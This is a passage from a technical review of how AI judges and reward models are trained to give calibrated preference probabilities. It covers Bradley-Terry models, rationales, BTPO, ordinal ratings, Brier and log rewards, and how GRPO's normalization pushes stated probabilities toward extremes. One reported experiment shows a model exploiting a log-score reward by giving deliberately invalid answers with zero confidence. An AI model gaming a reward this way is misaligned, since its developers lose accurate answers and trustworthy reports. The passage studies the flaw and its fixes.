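It is less clear whether this flexibility helps in practice. In tests by Mahan and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and a Bradley-Terry model both ranked about 73–74% of held-out pairs correctly, and the judge did better on RewardBench. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley-Terry models did better on pairs that test instruction following. Bradley-Terry models scored 57.0–63.4% across four base models, while a judge that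 outputs only a verdict scored 50.0–53.3%. The researchers suspect that texts with two competing responses are rare in pretraining data, which would make the judge's task harder to learn.

The same loss can train a model to judge one response at a time. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) ask the model whether a solution is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the solution's score. The loss trains the model to give the probability that a solution is correct among the training examples, which they balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. If 80% of a policy's solutions are correct, the model's odds must be multiplied by four to account for the different proportion, so a score of 0.5 should become 0.8.

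### Judges that never trained on votes

A developer can also skip the training, ask an existing chat model to choose between two responses, and read off its verdict probabilities. The argument above doesn't apply to those probabilities, because neither pretraining nor chat training compares the verdict with the vote of a randomly drawn annotator. Pretraining elicits the probability that "A" comes next in text of that kind, and chat training then changes the model for other reasons.

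In the tests by Mahan and colleagues, the untrained Llama model ranked only 52% of the held-out pairs correctly when it had to answer at once. A stronger model can rank well without any such training. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that Qwen3-14B gets 81.9% on RewardBench. But a good ranking doesn't imply usable probabilities. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked a judge to reply with one of four letters. The most likely alternatives to the letter it chose were punctuation marks and fragments of text. The other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, which means a probability of at most about 4 in 100 billion each. After normalization, a judge like this is practically certain of every verdict.

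Temperature scaling on held-out votes, with the limits described earlier, is a cheap way to connect an untrained judge to a stated population.

### What a written rationale changes

Many judges write a rationale before the verdict, because this often makes them more accurate. The untrained Llama model rose from 52% to 68% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. The preference probability is then

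P(A) = Σ π(r) · π("A" | r),

where the sum runs over every rationale r that the model might write.

Suppose a judge writes about accuracy 70% of the time and then gives A a probability of 0.99. The other 30% of the time it writes about brevity and gives A a probability of 0.02. The average is 0.70, but a single sampled rationale yields either 0.99 or 0.02. As forecasts of one annotator's vote, these single-sample probabilities have an expected Brier loss of 0.41, compared with 0.21 for the average and 0.25 for a constant report of 0.5.

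The verdict's probability is so extreme because the rationale has usually settled the verdict already. *Cherry-pick Override* had its judge fill in a reasoning field before the verdict field, and concluded that the verdict token merely copies a commitment made in the prose. The token's probability then shows how clearly that prose favors one side, not how often the model would have written prose favoring the other.

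To estimate the average, Zhang and colleagues sample 32 rationales and take the mean probability of "Yes". They call this majority voting, but a majority vote would keep only the winning answer and discard its share of the vote, as merging labels does. In the example with accuracy and brevity, the mean over 32 rationales has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 500 rationales. The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature. If the choice between accuracy and brevity depends on one token, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of rationales about accuracy from 70% to 84%.

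The average also reflects the model's unreliability. Zhang and colleagues show an algebra solution that contains a simplification error. In one sampled rationale, the model finds the error and answers "No", yet the mean probability of "Yes" is 0.438. Because the problem has a definite answer, this spread is epistemic uncertainty, not disagreement among people.

### Rationales written for a known answer

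Preference datasets rarely include rationales, so developers generate them. One method shows a language model the recorded winner and asks it to argue for that choice. Mahan and colleagues train on such data by adding the log loss on the rationale to the log loss on the verdict.

With p = 0.7, 70% of the training texts argue for A and end in "A", and 30% argue for B and end in "B". The loss is strictly proper for the text as a whole, so the optimal judge reproduces those shares. Its probability for A, averaged over rationales, is still 0.70. But in the training data the verdict always matches the rationale, so after any single rationale the optimal judge gives A a probability of 1 or 0.

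Suppose instead that the model writes each rationale without seeing the vote, and the developer keeps all of them. A rationale in favor of A then precedes the label "B" 30% of the time. The best prediction after any rationale is therefore a 0.70 probability of "A", so sampling one rationale is enough to obtain it. However, some of the training texts look inconsistent because the rationale favors one response and the label favors the other, and developers usually want to train on good reasoning.

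A common compromise is to let the judge write rationales without the answer and keep only those whose verdict matches the vote. This can distort the average as well. Assume that the judge writes one rationale per record and always follows it. If it argues for A with probability a, the share of A among the rationales that survive is

ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)).

Each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the judge's odds on A by p/(1 − p). A judge that starts by giving A a probability of one half therefore reaches the correct probability, p, after the first round and overshoots it in later rounds.

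| Training rationales, for p = 0.7 | Verdict for A after one rationale | Average over rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the vote, all kept | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Written to justify the vote | 1 or 0 | 0.70 |
| Filtered by the vote, first round | 1 or 0 | 0.70 |
| Filtered by the vote, second round | 1 or 0 | 0.84 |
| Filtered by the vote, third round | 1 or 0 | 0.93 |

Keeping exactly one matching rationale for every recorded vote would prevent the overshoot, since the votes would then keep their original shares.

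Mahan and colleagues also found that a judge trained on rationales written for a known answer did well on pairs like those in its training data, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They guess that the judge writes different rationales of its own on new tasks. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) indicated the best response in the prompt when their model couldn't identify it, and noticed that the resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

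Mahan and colleagues trained their most accurate judge with DPO on pairs of rationales, one reaching the right verdict and the other the wrong one. It scored 81.9% on RewardBench. But, as described earlier, DPO makes the policy's outputs exaggerate majorities. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.7, a judge that initially chooses A half the time ends up choosing it more than 99.9% of the time.

### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

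A more principled approach treats the rationale as a hidden variable, one that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. Feng and colleagues took this approach in October 2025 and later renamed their method Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO).

Their model judges each response separately. It writes a thought about the response, and then the software appends a question such as "Is this response good?" and reads the probability of "Yes". The average of this probability over all possible thoughts serves as the response's Bradley-Terry strength. With P_W for the winner's average and P_L for the loser's, the probability of the recorded vote is

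P_W / (P_W + P_L).

If A averages 0.56 and B averages 0.24, the model gives A a preference probability of 0.70. As in any Bradley-Terry model, this probability depends only on the ratio of the two strengths, and the model cannot represent cyclic preferences.

The formula averages the "Yes" probabilities before dividing, and reversing that order can change the result. Suppose half of A's thoughts lead to a "Yes" probability of 0.90 and half to 0.22, while B always gets 0.24. Averaging first gives 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. Dividing first gives 0.79 for half of the thoughts and 0.48 for the other half, which average to 0.63.

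The loss is −ln P_W + ln(P_W + P_L), and both logarithms contain averages over too many thoughts to list. The usual remedy is Jensen's inequality, which makes the logarithm of an average at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For a loss of the form −ln(average), this gives an upper bound that is easy to estimate, and lowering the bound limits how high the loss can be. Here, the inequality gives an upper bound on the first term but a lower bound on the second. Their sum is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss, so training could lower the sum while the true loss rises.

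Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient directly instead:

∇loss = −[P_L / (P_W + P_L)] · (∇ln P_W − ∇ln P_L).

The factor in square brackets, which is the probability that the model currently gives to the losing response, makes the objective honest. If the model reports q for A, votes for A push q up with a total weight of p(1 − q), and votes for B push it down with a total weight of (1 − p)q. These balance only at q = p. Without the factor, the weights would be p and 1 − p, so the majority would always win and the scores would keep moving apart. When the researchers removed the factor from the objective for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics.

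The remaining gradients are estimated from sampled thoughts, four for each response in the experiments. Each thought gets a weight equal to its "Yes" probability divided by the sum of all four. For example, thoughts with "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 get weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. For the winning response, the update makes thoughts with above-average weights more likely and the others less likely, and raises the "Yes" probability after each thought. The update does the reverse for the losing response. The estimates become exact only as the number of thoughts grows, so training with four optimizes an approximation of the honest objective.

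The table compares the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training (first figure) with BTPO (second figure).

| Base model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 67.1% → 68.5% | 57.0% → 58.7% | 76.3% → 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% → 70.4% | 58.7% → 60.1% | 84.5% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 69.2% → 70.5% | 58.7% → 61.4% | 77.2% → 81.6% |
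| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.4% → 72.2% | 63.4% → 65.2% | 80.4% → 84.2% |

BTPO wins all twelve comparisons, most clearly in mathematics, where writing out the steps should help most. But each test used one thought per response, generated by always picking the most likely token, while the loss is defined on an average over thoughts.

### Distributions over quality ratings

A model can avoid sampling by representing its uncertainty in one step. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this with the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM). The model reads one response, and its probabilities for the tokens "1" to "9", normalized to add up to 1, form a distribution over quality ratings. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from B's. Training minimizes the negative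 logarithm of the probability that the recorded winner beats the other response.

The model can produce a probability of exactly 0.7, for instance if B always gets a 5 while A gets a 9 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3. It can also represent weak cycles. If A's ratings are 2, 4 and 9, B's are 1, 6 and 8, and C's are 3, 5 and 7, all equally likely, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. It still can't represent the 70% cycle, because three independent ratings can't produce a cycle in which all three probabilities exceed about 62%.

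If two responses both have ratings spread evenly from 1 to 9, they tie 11% of the time, and each beats the other with probability 0.44. The data contain no ties, so the loss is lower for distributions that avoid them, even if that means splitting a response's ratings between high and low values. A wide distribution therefore does not necessarily mean that annotators disagree about the response.

For policy training, the paper reduces each score distribution to its mean, which can rank a response above one it would usually lose to. For example, if response A gets a 9 with probability 0.45 and a 4 otherwise, its mean is 6.25. That is higher than the mean of a response that always gets a 5, but A loses to that response 55% of the time.

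Votes alone don't determine what a rating of 7 means, so the researchers add labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" for individual responses. Their region flooding tuning steers the ratings of these responses towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. The paper reports these results on RewardBench, where "error" is expected calibration error.

| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
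| Qwen2.5 without this training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM with region flooding tuning | 90.9% | 5.2% |

These improvements are large, but the test doesn't measure the calibration of preference probabilities. The researchers grouped the ratings into the three quality levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and humans had checked. A model can be calibrated on whether a response is good and still mispredict how many people prefer it to another good one. The test also favors region tuning, which trains on the same three levels. In pairwise tests on RewardBench, region tuning lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%.

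Region tuning can also move the pair probability away from p. If one response is labeled "good" and the other "bad", the model best satisfies the objective by keeping all their ratings in separate ranges. The pair probability is then 1, even if 30% of annotators chose the "bad" response.

### The verdict margin as confidence

*CAMEL* (Zhu et al., February 2026) uses the verdict probabilities to decide whether a judge should write a rationale. The judge first gives a one-token verdict, and the judge's confidence is the absolute log-odds |ln(P(A)/P(B))|. If the confidence is at least 5, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge writes a reflection and gives a second verdict.

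On three preference datasets, accuracy rose steadily with the margin. This shows that the margin separates easy pairs from hard ones, but it isn't evidence of calibration, because doubling every margin would change the probabilities without changing the order of the pairs. If the probabilities were honest, a margin of 5 would mean that 99.3% of annotators agree.

| Version, 14 billion parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
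|---|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Reflection below a margin of 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Reflection on every pair | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |

Selective reflection achieves most of the accuracy gain with less computation. However, these benchmarks designate a winner for each pair, so a low margin usually means that the judge has missed something. On a pair where 70% of people prefer A, an honest judge has a margin of 0.847 and will always reflect. Further reasoning can't settle a disagreement among annotators, and the second verdict follows a single rationale, so its token probability may again be close to 0 or 1.

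### What developers have published

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta, TikTok and DeepSeek have published work on generative judges, including the papers on verifiers, BTPO and *CAMEL*. These papers describe research models, which the companies haven't necessarily used to train released products. They mainly report accuracies or the number of problems solved after selecting the best of several answers, rather than calibration errors.

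DeepSeek's judge, described by Liu and colleagues, has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's Gemma 2. It generates its own principles for each prompt, critiques the responses against them, and gives each response an integer score from 1 to 10. The researchers use more computation by sampling several critiques and adding up the scores. They suggest that if each set of principles represents a point of view, many samples may reflect the real distribution of judgments more accurately.

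The sum can't show that distribution because it keeps only the average rating. Counting how often A scores higher would give a share, but the training doesn't tie it to the share of annotators who prefer A. It rewards the judge for identifying the best response, regardless of how large a majority preferred it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reprints DeepSeek's own comparison of the generative judge with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. The judge scored higher on RewardBench (86.9% to 81.7%), but the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on the preference portion of the PPE benchmark (68.3% to 64.7%).

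## Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Developers can also train a generative judge by reinforcement learning. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, a program computes a reward by comparing the verdict with the recorded vote, and the training algorithm makes texts with high rewards more likely. This method doesn't require example rationales for the judge to imitate. Whether the resulting probabilities are honest depends on both the reward and the algorithm. Even if the reward is a proper scoring rule, one common normalization step in the algorithm can make it improper.

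### Rewarding the right verdict

The simplest reward is 1 if the verdict matches the vote and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, and the judge answers A with probability a. Its expected reward is

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, and a judge earns 1 for matching a random annotator's label and 0 otherwise. A judge that answers A 70% of the time (a = 0.7) earns 0.58 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.70. This reward is the linear score, with the frequency of a verdict in place of a reported probability. The judge maximizes its expected reward by always giving the majority verdict, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99, so the objective doesn't yield honest preference probabilities.

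It also makes sampling many rationales an unreliable way to estimate p. At the optimum, a judge sampled 32 times picks A all 32 times. If training stops earlier, the verdicts will still vary, but the share that favors A will depend on how far training got as well as on the annotators.

Many training runs add a Kullback-Leibler penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting model. If the algorithm leaves the reward unscaled, the optimal judge's odds of picking A are its starting odds times e^((2p − 1)/β). In principle, p can be recovered from these odds. But with β = 0.01 and even starting odds, the judge picks A 88% of the time at p = 0.51 and 99.995% of the time at p = 0.55, so in practice any preference beyond a near-tie looks unanimous.

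Several recent judges use this reward. *J1* (2025) describes two, built on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and adds a reward for giving the same verdict when the order of the responses is swapped. Consistency is desirable, but rewarding it can also discourage split verdicts, because a judge that independently picks response A 70% of the time in each order gives the same verdict in both orders only 58% of the time. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge to predict which of two research ideas has the higher potential impact, again with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. DeepSeek's judge, described earlier, also learned from a reward for picking the best response. Such judges can still rank well, since a developer wants a judge to always choose the likelier answer when a pair has a definite one.

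### Rewarding a stated probability

The remedy is to have the judge write its probability q that A wins, and to compute its reward from q with a strictly proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the reward is 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, apply this to preference judges. A text without a readable number earns 0. They also test a logarithmic reward, which clips the stated number to between 0.001 and 0.999 so that a single confident miss can't cost an unlimited amount. They prove that under either reward the best judge always writes a readable number, always writes the same number for a given pair, and writes the true p (for the log reward, p after clipping). The proof for the Brier reward splits the expected reward of a readable answer into

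1 − p(1 − p) − (average q − p)² − variance of q.

The variance term matters for judges that write rationales, because the probability they state can change with the rationale. The earlier judge, whose probability for A was either 0.99 or 0.02, states 0.70 on average but receives an average reward of only 0.59, while a judge that always states 0.70 receives 0.79. The Brier reward is therefore highest when every rationale ends in 0.70, and one sample is then enough to obtain the judge's probability.

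*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forecasting world events, shows that the log score is no longer proper if a developer clips it only by putting a floor under the probability of the outcome that occurred. With a floor of 0.001 and a true probability of 0.0005, a judge scores slightly higher by stating 0 than by stating the truth. This hardly matters for preferences, which are rarely that lopsided.

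### Fifty thousand single votes

Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary supervised training, giving each a budget of 50,000 labels. The supervised judges trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. They learned to imitate texts that state the share observed in those labels. The reinforcement learning judges trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each. Both kinds of judge started from Gemma-2-9B or Qwen-2.5-7B.

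The labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash rather than people. For each label, the researchers randomly drew one of seven personas (such as a safety advocate, a "concision champion" or an everyday user), with four times the weight on the everyday user. The stated population is therefore one language model in seven roles, and p is the vote share among its labels.

The table gives results for Gemma, then Qwen, on 1,000 held-out prompts with ten labels each. The second column is the mean squared difference from the share of the ten votes.

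| Method | Error against vote share | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a confidence after reasoning | 0.107 / 0.157 | 79% / 72% | 0.087 / 0.169 | 0.145 / 0.197 |
| Untrained, share of 30 sampled verdicts | 0.122 / 0.184 | 79% / 73% | 0.137 / 0.208 | 0.151 / 0.221 |
| Untrained, verdict-token probability | 0.116 / 0.178 | 81% / 74% | 0.129 / 0.210 | 0.142 / 0.213 |
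| The same with temperature scaling | 0.084 / 0.117 | 81% / 74% | 0.083 / 0.153 | 0.122 / 0.165 |
| Supervised training on vote shares | 0.097 / 0.114 | 83% / 83% | 0.097 / 0.134 | 0.126 / 0.139 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 / 0.089 | 87% / 86% | 0.088 / 0.102 | 0.095 / 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 / 0.119 | 85% / 82% | 0.114 / 0.147 | 0.117 / 0.147 |

The Gemma figures show why ECE alone is misleading. Temperature scaling (0.083) and the untrained judge that states a confidence after reasoning (0.087) both have a lower ECE than the Brier-trained judge (0.088), though the untrained judge's lead is tiny. But the trained judge has a much better Brier score, 0.095, compared with 0.122 for temperature scaling and 0.145 for the untrained judge. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is about the same size in every bin, the reliability term is 0.007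 for temperature scaling and 0.008 for the trained judge. Almost all of the difference between their Brier scores then comes from resolution, which temperature scaling can't improve.

But the last two columns don't test whether preference probabilities are honest either. Li and colleagues scored the judges in these columns against the majority of the ten votes and skipped ties. If each voter has a 0.7 probability of preferring A, A wins about 95% of the untied ten-vote majorities. The scoring therefore favors a judge that forecasts the majority, and a judge that correctly states 0.70 looks badly underconfident.

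The error against the vote share is the only relevant measure here. The Brier-trained judge has the lowest error with both models. Its lead over temperature scaling is 24% on Qwen but only 9% on Gemma, where its lead by Brier score is 23%. The errors are also large. An average squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points, and sampling noise in ten votes would account for at most 16 points on its own.

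Li and colleagues conclude that many single labels are more useful than fewer averaged ones. Their main comparison changes both the number of prompts and the training method, so it can't show how much each contributed. They also trained a Qwen judge with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. It improved on the untrained judge but did worse than the one trained on 50,000 single votes, which supports their explanation that variety in the prompts matters. The table doesn't include a more direct comparison, next-token training of the verdict on the same 50,000 votes, which is also an honest objective and much simpler.

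The supervised method also has a minor flaw. A judge trained to imitate written vote shares learns a distribution over possible shares. If p = 0.95, ten votes are unanimous 60% of the time, so the number it is most likely to write is 1.0, not 0.95. Averaging its sampled outputs would correct this.

The log reward did worse than the Brier reward on every measure in the table, with both models, and worse than temperature scaling on the vote share. The population optimum can't explain the gap between the two rewards, because both are proper up to clipping and so have the same optimum within the clipping limits. Li and colleagues suspect that the log reward's heavy penalties for confident errors make training unstable. This seems plausible, because the log rewards range from −6.9 to nearly 0, while the Brier rewards stay between 0 and 1.

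Training with the Brier reward also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. A judge's probabilities before and after the responses are swapped should sum to 1. The Qwen judge's sums were off by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.20 for temperature scaling.

Tests against human judgments were more limited. On 1,000 comparisons with three human annotators each, the Brier-trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. On a set of 900 Chatbot Arena prompts, the human preference rate for Gemma 1.0 over Gemma 1.1 was 43%, and the closest judge predicted 37%. This second test compares predictions with a human vote share, but only as a single average over all the prompts.

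### Combining correctness with a scoring rule

A developer may want a model to give a good answer and an honest confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do both with the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the stated confidence. One might worry that a model could earn more by giving a hopeless answer with a confidence of 0, since that forecast is always right. Their theorem rules this out. For any answer, the best q is the probability p that the answer is correct, and among answers with honest confidences, the likeliest one earns the most. The reason is short. With q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

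The result extends to other proper losses S(q, c) if λ, the reward for a correct answer, is at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every p. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, so λ = 1 suffices. For the log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no finite λ works for every p. With the log loss and λ = 1, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

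Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. With the log score, it almost always gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was a perfect 0. With the Brier score, it got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02. The log version avoided this collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, where it reached 59.5% accuracy against 62.1% for the Brier version.

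On the same questions, a model trained only for correctness got 63.0% right, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 each. Both equal its error rate, as happens when a model gives near-certain confidence every time. It had never been trained to state a confidence, so the task was partly unfamiliar. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of only 0.03, but its average ECE on six other datasets was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model.

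The theorem concerns answers rather than preferences. HotpotQA has a reference answer for each question, so the confidence expresses epistemic uncertainty. The same algebra applies to preferences if "correct" means matching a random annotator's vote. If that annotator prefers A with probability p = 0.7, the best judge answers A with a confidence of 0.7, for an expected reward of 0.49. Answering B with a confidence of 0.3 gives only 0.09. A judge that states a probability for A doesn't need the correctness term, however. With only two possible verdicts, it can't choose an answer that is sure to be wrong and report low confidence in it, because a 30% confidence in B is the same report as a 70% confidence in A.

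### How normalization undoes the incentive

All of this assumes that the algorithm maximizes the average reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that *J1*, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* and Li and colleagues all use, doesn't quite do so. For each pair, it samples a group of judgments and scores them against the same vote. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Judgments with a positive result become more likely.

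Subtracting the average reward is harmless because it only multiplies the expected update by a constant (3/4 for a group of four), which doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the spread of the rewards distorts the update, because the spread depends on which way the vote went.

Suppose the judge's stated numbers cluster closely around q, with standard deviation s. Over such a short range the Brier reward is nearly a straight line. After a vote for A it rises with slope 2(1 − q), so the rewards have a spread of 2(1 − q)s. After a vote for B it falls with slope 2q, and the spread is 2qs. Without the division, a judgment that states x instead of q has the expected advantage

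p · 2(1 − q)(x − q) − (1 − p) · 2q(x − q) = 2(p − q)(x − q).

Higher numbers gain if q is below p and lose if q is above it, so the judge settles at p. Now divide each term by its own spread:

p(x − q)/s − (1 − p)(x − q)/s = (2p − 1)(x − q)/s.

The expected reward no longer depends on how close the judge's stated probability q is to p. If p is above one half, raising q always increases the expected reward, even when q is already 0.95. The Brier reward, which favours honest probabilities, has become the linear score, which pushes q towards 0 or 1.

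At q = 0.9, the reward falls nine times as steeply after a vote for B as it rises after a vote for A. This asymmetry pushes a report of 0.9 down when only 70% prefer A, and the division removes it. The division also removes the asymmetry from the log score, whose slopes are 1/q and −1/(1 − q), and from any other smooth scoring rule whose slopes are not zero.

Ye and colleagues derive the general version for large groups, with any number of outcomes. The update behaves as if each outcome's probability had first been divided by the spread of its rewards. With two outcomes and a small spread, the judge moves towards a target whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the judge's current odds. At p = 0.7, this target stays above the judge's stated probability even as that probability rises: a judge that states 0.5 moves towards 0.70, one that states 0.70 towards 0.84, and one that states 0.90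 towards 0.95.

The distortion depends on how the stated numbers are spread. If they cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, both votes produce the same spread and there is no distortion, so the problem can go unnoticed early in training and grow as the judge becomes more consistent. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, so the distortion also fades if the spread falls far below that constant. Ye and colleagues note that with three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

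### Evidence and fixes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this in a simulation with a log reward. They divided 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own true probability of a "yes", and trained a minimal model to state a probability for each category. Under GRPO, the model learned to state 0.01, the lowest number available, when the true probability was below one half, and 0.99 when it was above. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, close to the 0.24 that the derivation implies for uniform true probabilities. The less likely answer then has an average probability of 0.25, and stating 0.01 or 0.99 instead of 0 or 1 reduces the error by about 0.01. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the ECE was 0.002.

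They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching down a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

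RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other judgments in the group, and PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. Neither divides by the spread of the group's rewards in these tests. Accuracy is nearly the same for all four, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice a difference between them. The GRPO run's reward on validation data did start to fall early. Stopping then would have limited the damage, but Bereket and Leskovec deliberately kept training to see where the reward would end up.

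For the Brier reward they computed only the biased advantages and trained no model, but two forecasting papers did train models with it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% fell in those ranges. Ye and colleagues made the same comparison in a larger model, using both the Brier and the log reward. The division gradually worsened both scores, whichever one the model trained on. Accuracy stayed about the same, and most of the loss was in reliability.

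The fix is therefore to leave out the division, as Damani and colleagues did, but this has side effects. Turtel and colleagues' modified model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish, and they added penalties for that in later runs.

Dividing by a spread computed over a whole batch of examples avoids the tilt, because votes for A and votes for B then share a divisor, but it can cause other problems. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) studied a training recipe for biomedical text classifiers that adds a scoring-rule reward of this kind to the ordinary log loss. Normalizing over the batch amplified the noisy reward term by a factor of 3.6 to 15, and chance-adjusted accuracy was 2.5 to 3 points lower than with the log loss alone. After temperature scaling, no objective gave clearly better calibration than the log loss. These classifiers output probabilities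 directly, and there is little reason to use reinforcement learning for a judge that can do the same. The argument for reinforcement learning applies to judges that reason first and then write a number.

This is harder to apply to the gains of Li and colleagues, because they give their GRPO settings but don't say whether they kept the division. If they did, the improvement over the untrained judges still doesn't contradict this. Their judges trained for one pass with a low learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have kept them well short of the extremes. Much of the gain is also in how often the judges agree with the majority, which even a linear score would reward.

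In the table, the log-trained Gemma judge has an ECE of 0.114 and a Brier score of 0.117. These near-equal values could mean that it states almost nothing but 0 and 1, as with the correctness-only model on HotpotQA, but a judge that was right 88% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.77 would get nearly the same two figures. A histogram of the stated probabilities would distinguish these cases. A better test would compare two runs on the same preference votes, one with the division and one without, scored against vote shares from many annotators.

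## What token-level and step-level rewards estimate

One score for a long response doesn't show which parts were good or bad, so some reward models score every token, and others, known as process reward models, score every step of a worked solution. Developers use these finer scores to guide reinforcement learning, to search among partial solutions and to abandon bad ones early. Many of the scores lie between 0 and 1, or can be mapped there with a logistic function, but almost none is a preference probability. Most step-level models are trained without preference data to predict whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct.

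### Token rewards that matter only as a sum

The simplest approach gives every token a reward, adds up the rewards in each response and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the totals. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write the preference model this way in *From r to Q*. The probability that response A beats response B is then the logistic function of the difference between their totals, and the argument for honesty applies to it unchanged. That argument doesn't extend to the individual token rewards, because the loss depends only on the totals.

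A prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the possible responses are "Probably Canberra." and "Probably Sydney." Here are two ways to distribute the reward.

| Assignment and response | "Probably" | City | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Canberra | 0 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.847 |
| First, Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, Canberra | 3 | −4 | 1.847 | 0.847 |
| Second, Sydney | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

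Both assignments give Canberra a preference probability of 0.70 and have the same loss on every vote, but the second gives "Sydney" a higher reward than "Canberra". Applying the logistic function to the reward for "Canberra" gives 0.70 under the first assignment and 0.02 under the second, so the result can't be a preference probability.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the whole family of equivalent assignments. Pick any prefix, meaning the prompt plus the response so far. Add an amount to the reward of the token that leads into the prefix, and subtract the same amount from every token that can follow it. Each complete response through that prefix keeps its total. In symbols, the new reward is

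r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(next prefix) − Φ(s),

where s is the current prefix, a is the next token and Φ is any function that is zero for finished responses. More data can't settle which assignment is right, since all of them predict the same votes on every pair of complete responses.

When two responses differ only in their last token, preference labels determine the difference between those two tokens' rewards, which equals the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other. When the responses differ in an earlier token, the labels don't isolate the difference in that token's reward, because the later tokens follow different prefixes and can have different rewards even when they are identical.

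The ambiguity is harmless for a policy trained all the way to its optimum, because equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, a 1999 result that Rafailov and colleagues cite. It matters when someone interprets the score of a single token or compares unfinished responses by their partial totals. A trained network may still distribute its rewards sensibly, but that would come from its architecture and how it generalizes, not from the loss.

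### Log-ratios between two language models

DPO's implicit reward, discussed earlier, gives each token the reward

β ln(π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix)).

The log-ratio form prevents rewards from being shifted freely between tokens. Each model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token's log-ratio lowers those of some alternatives. The total reward of every possible response, known up to a constant for each prompt, determines the policy's distribution over whole responses and therefore every token's log-ratio.

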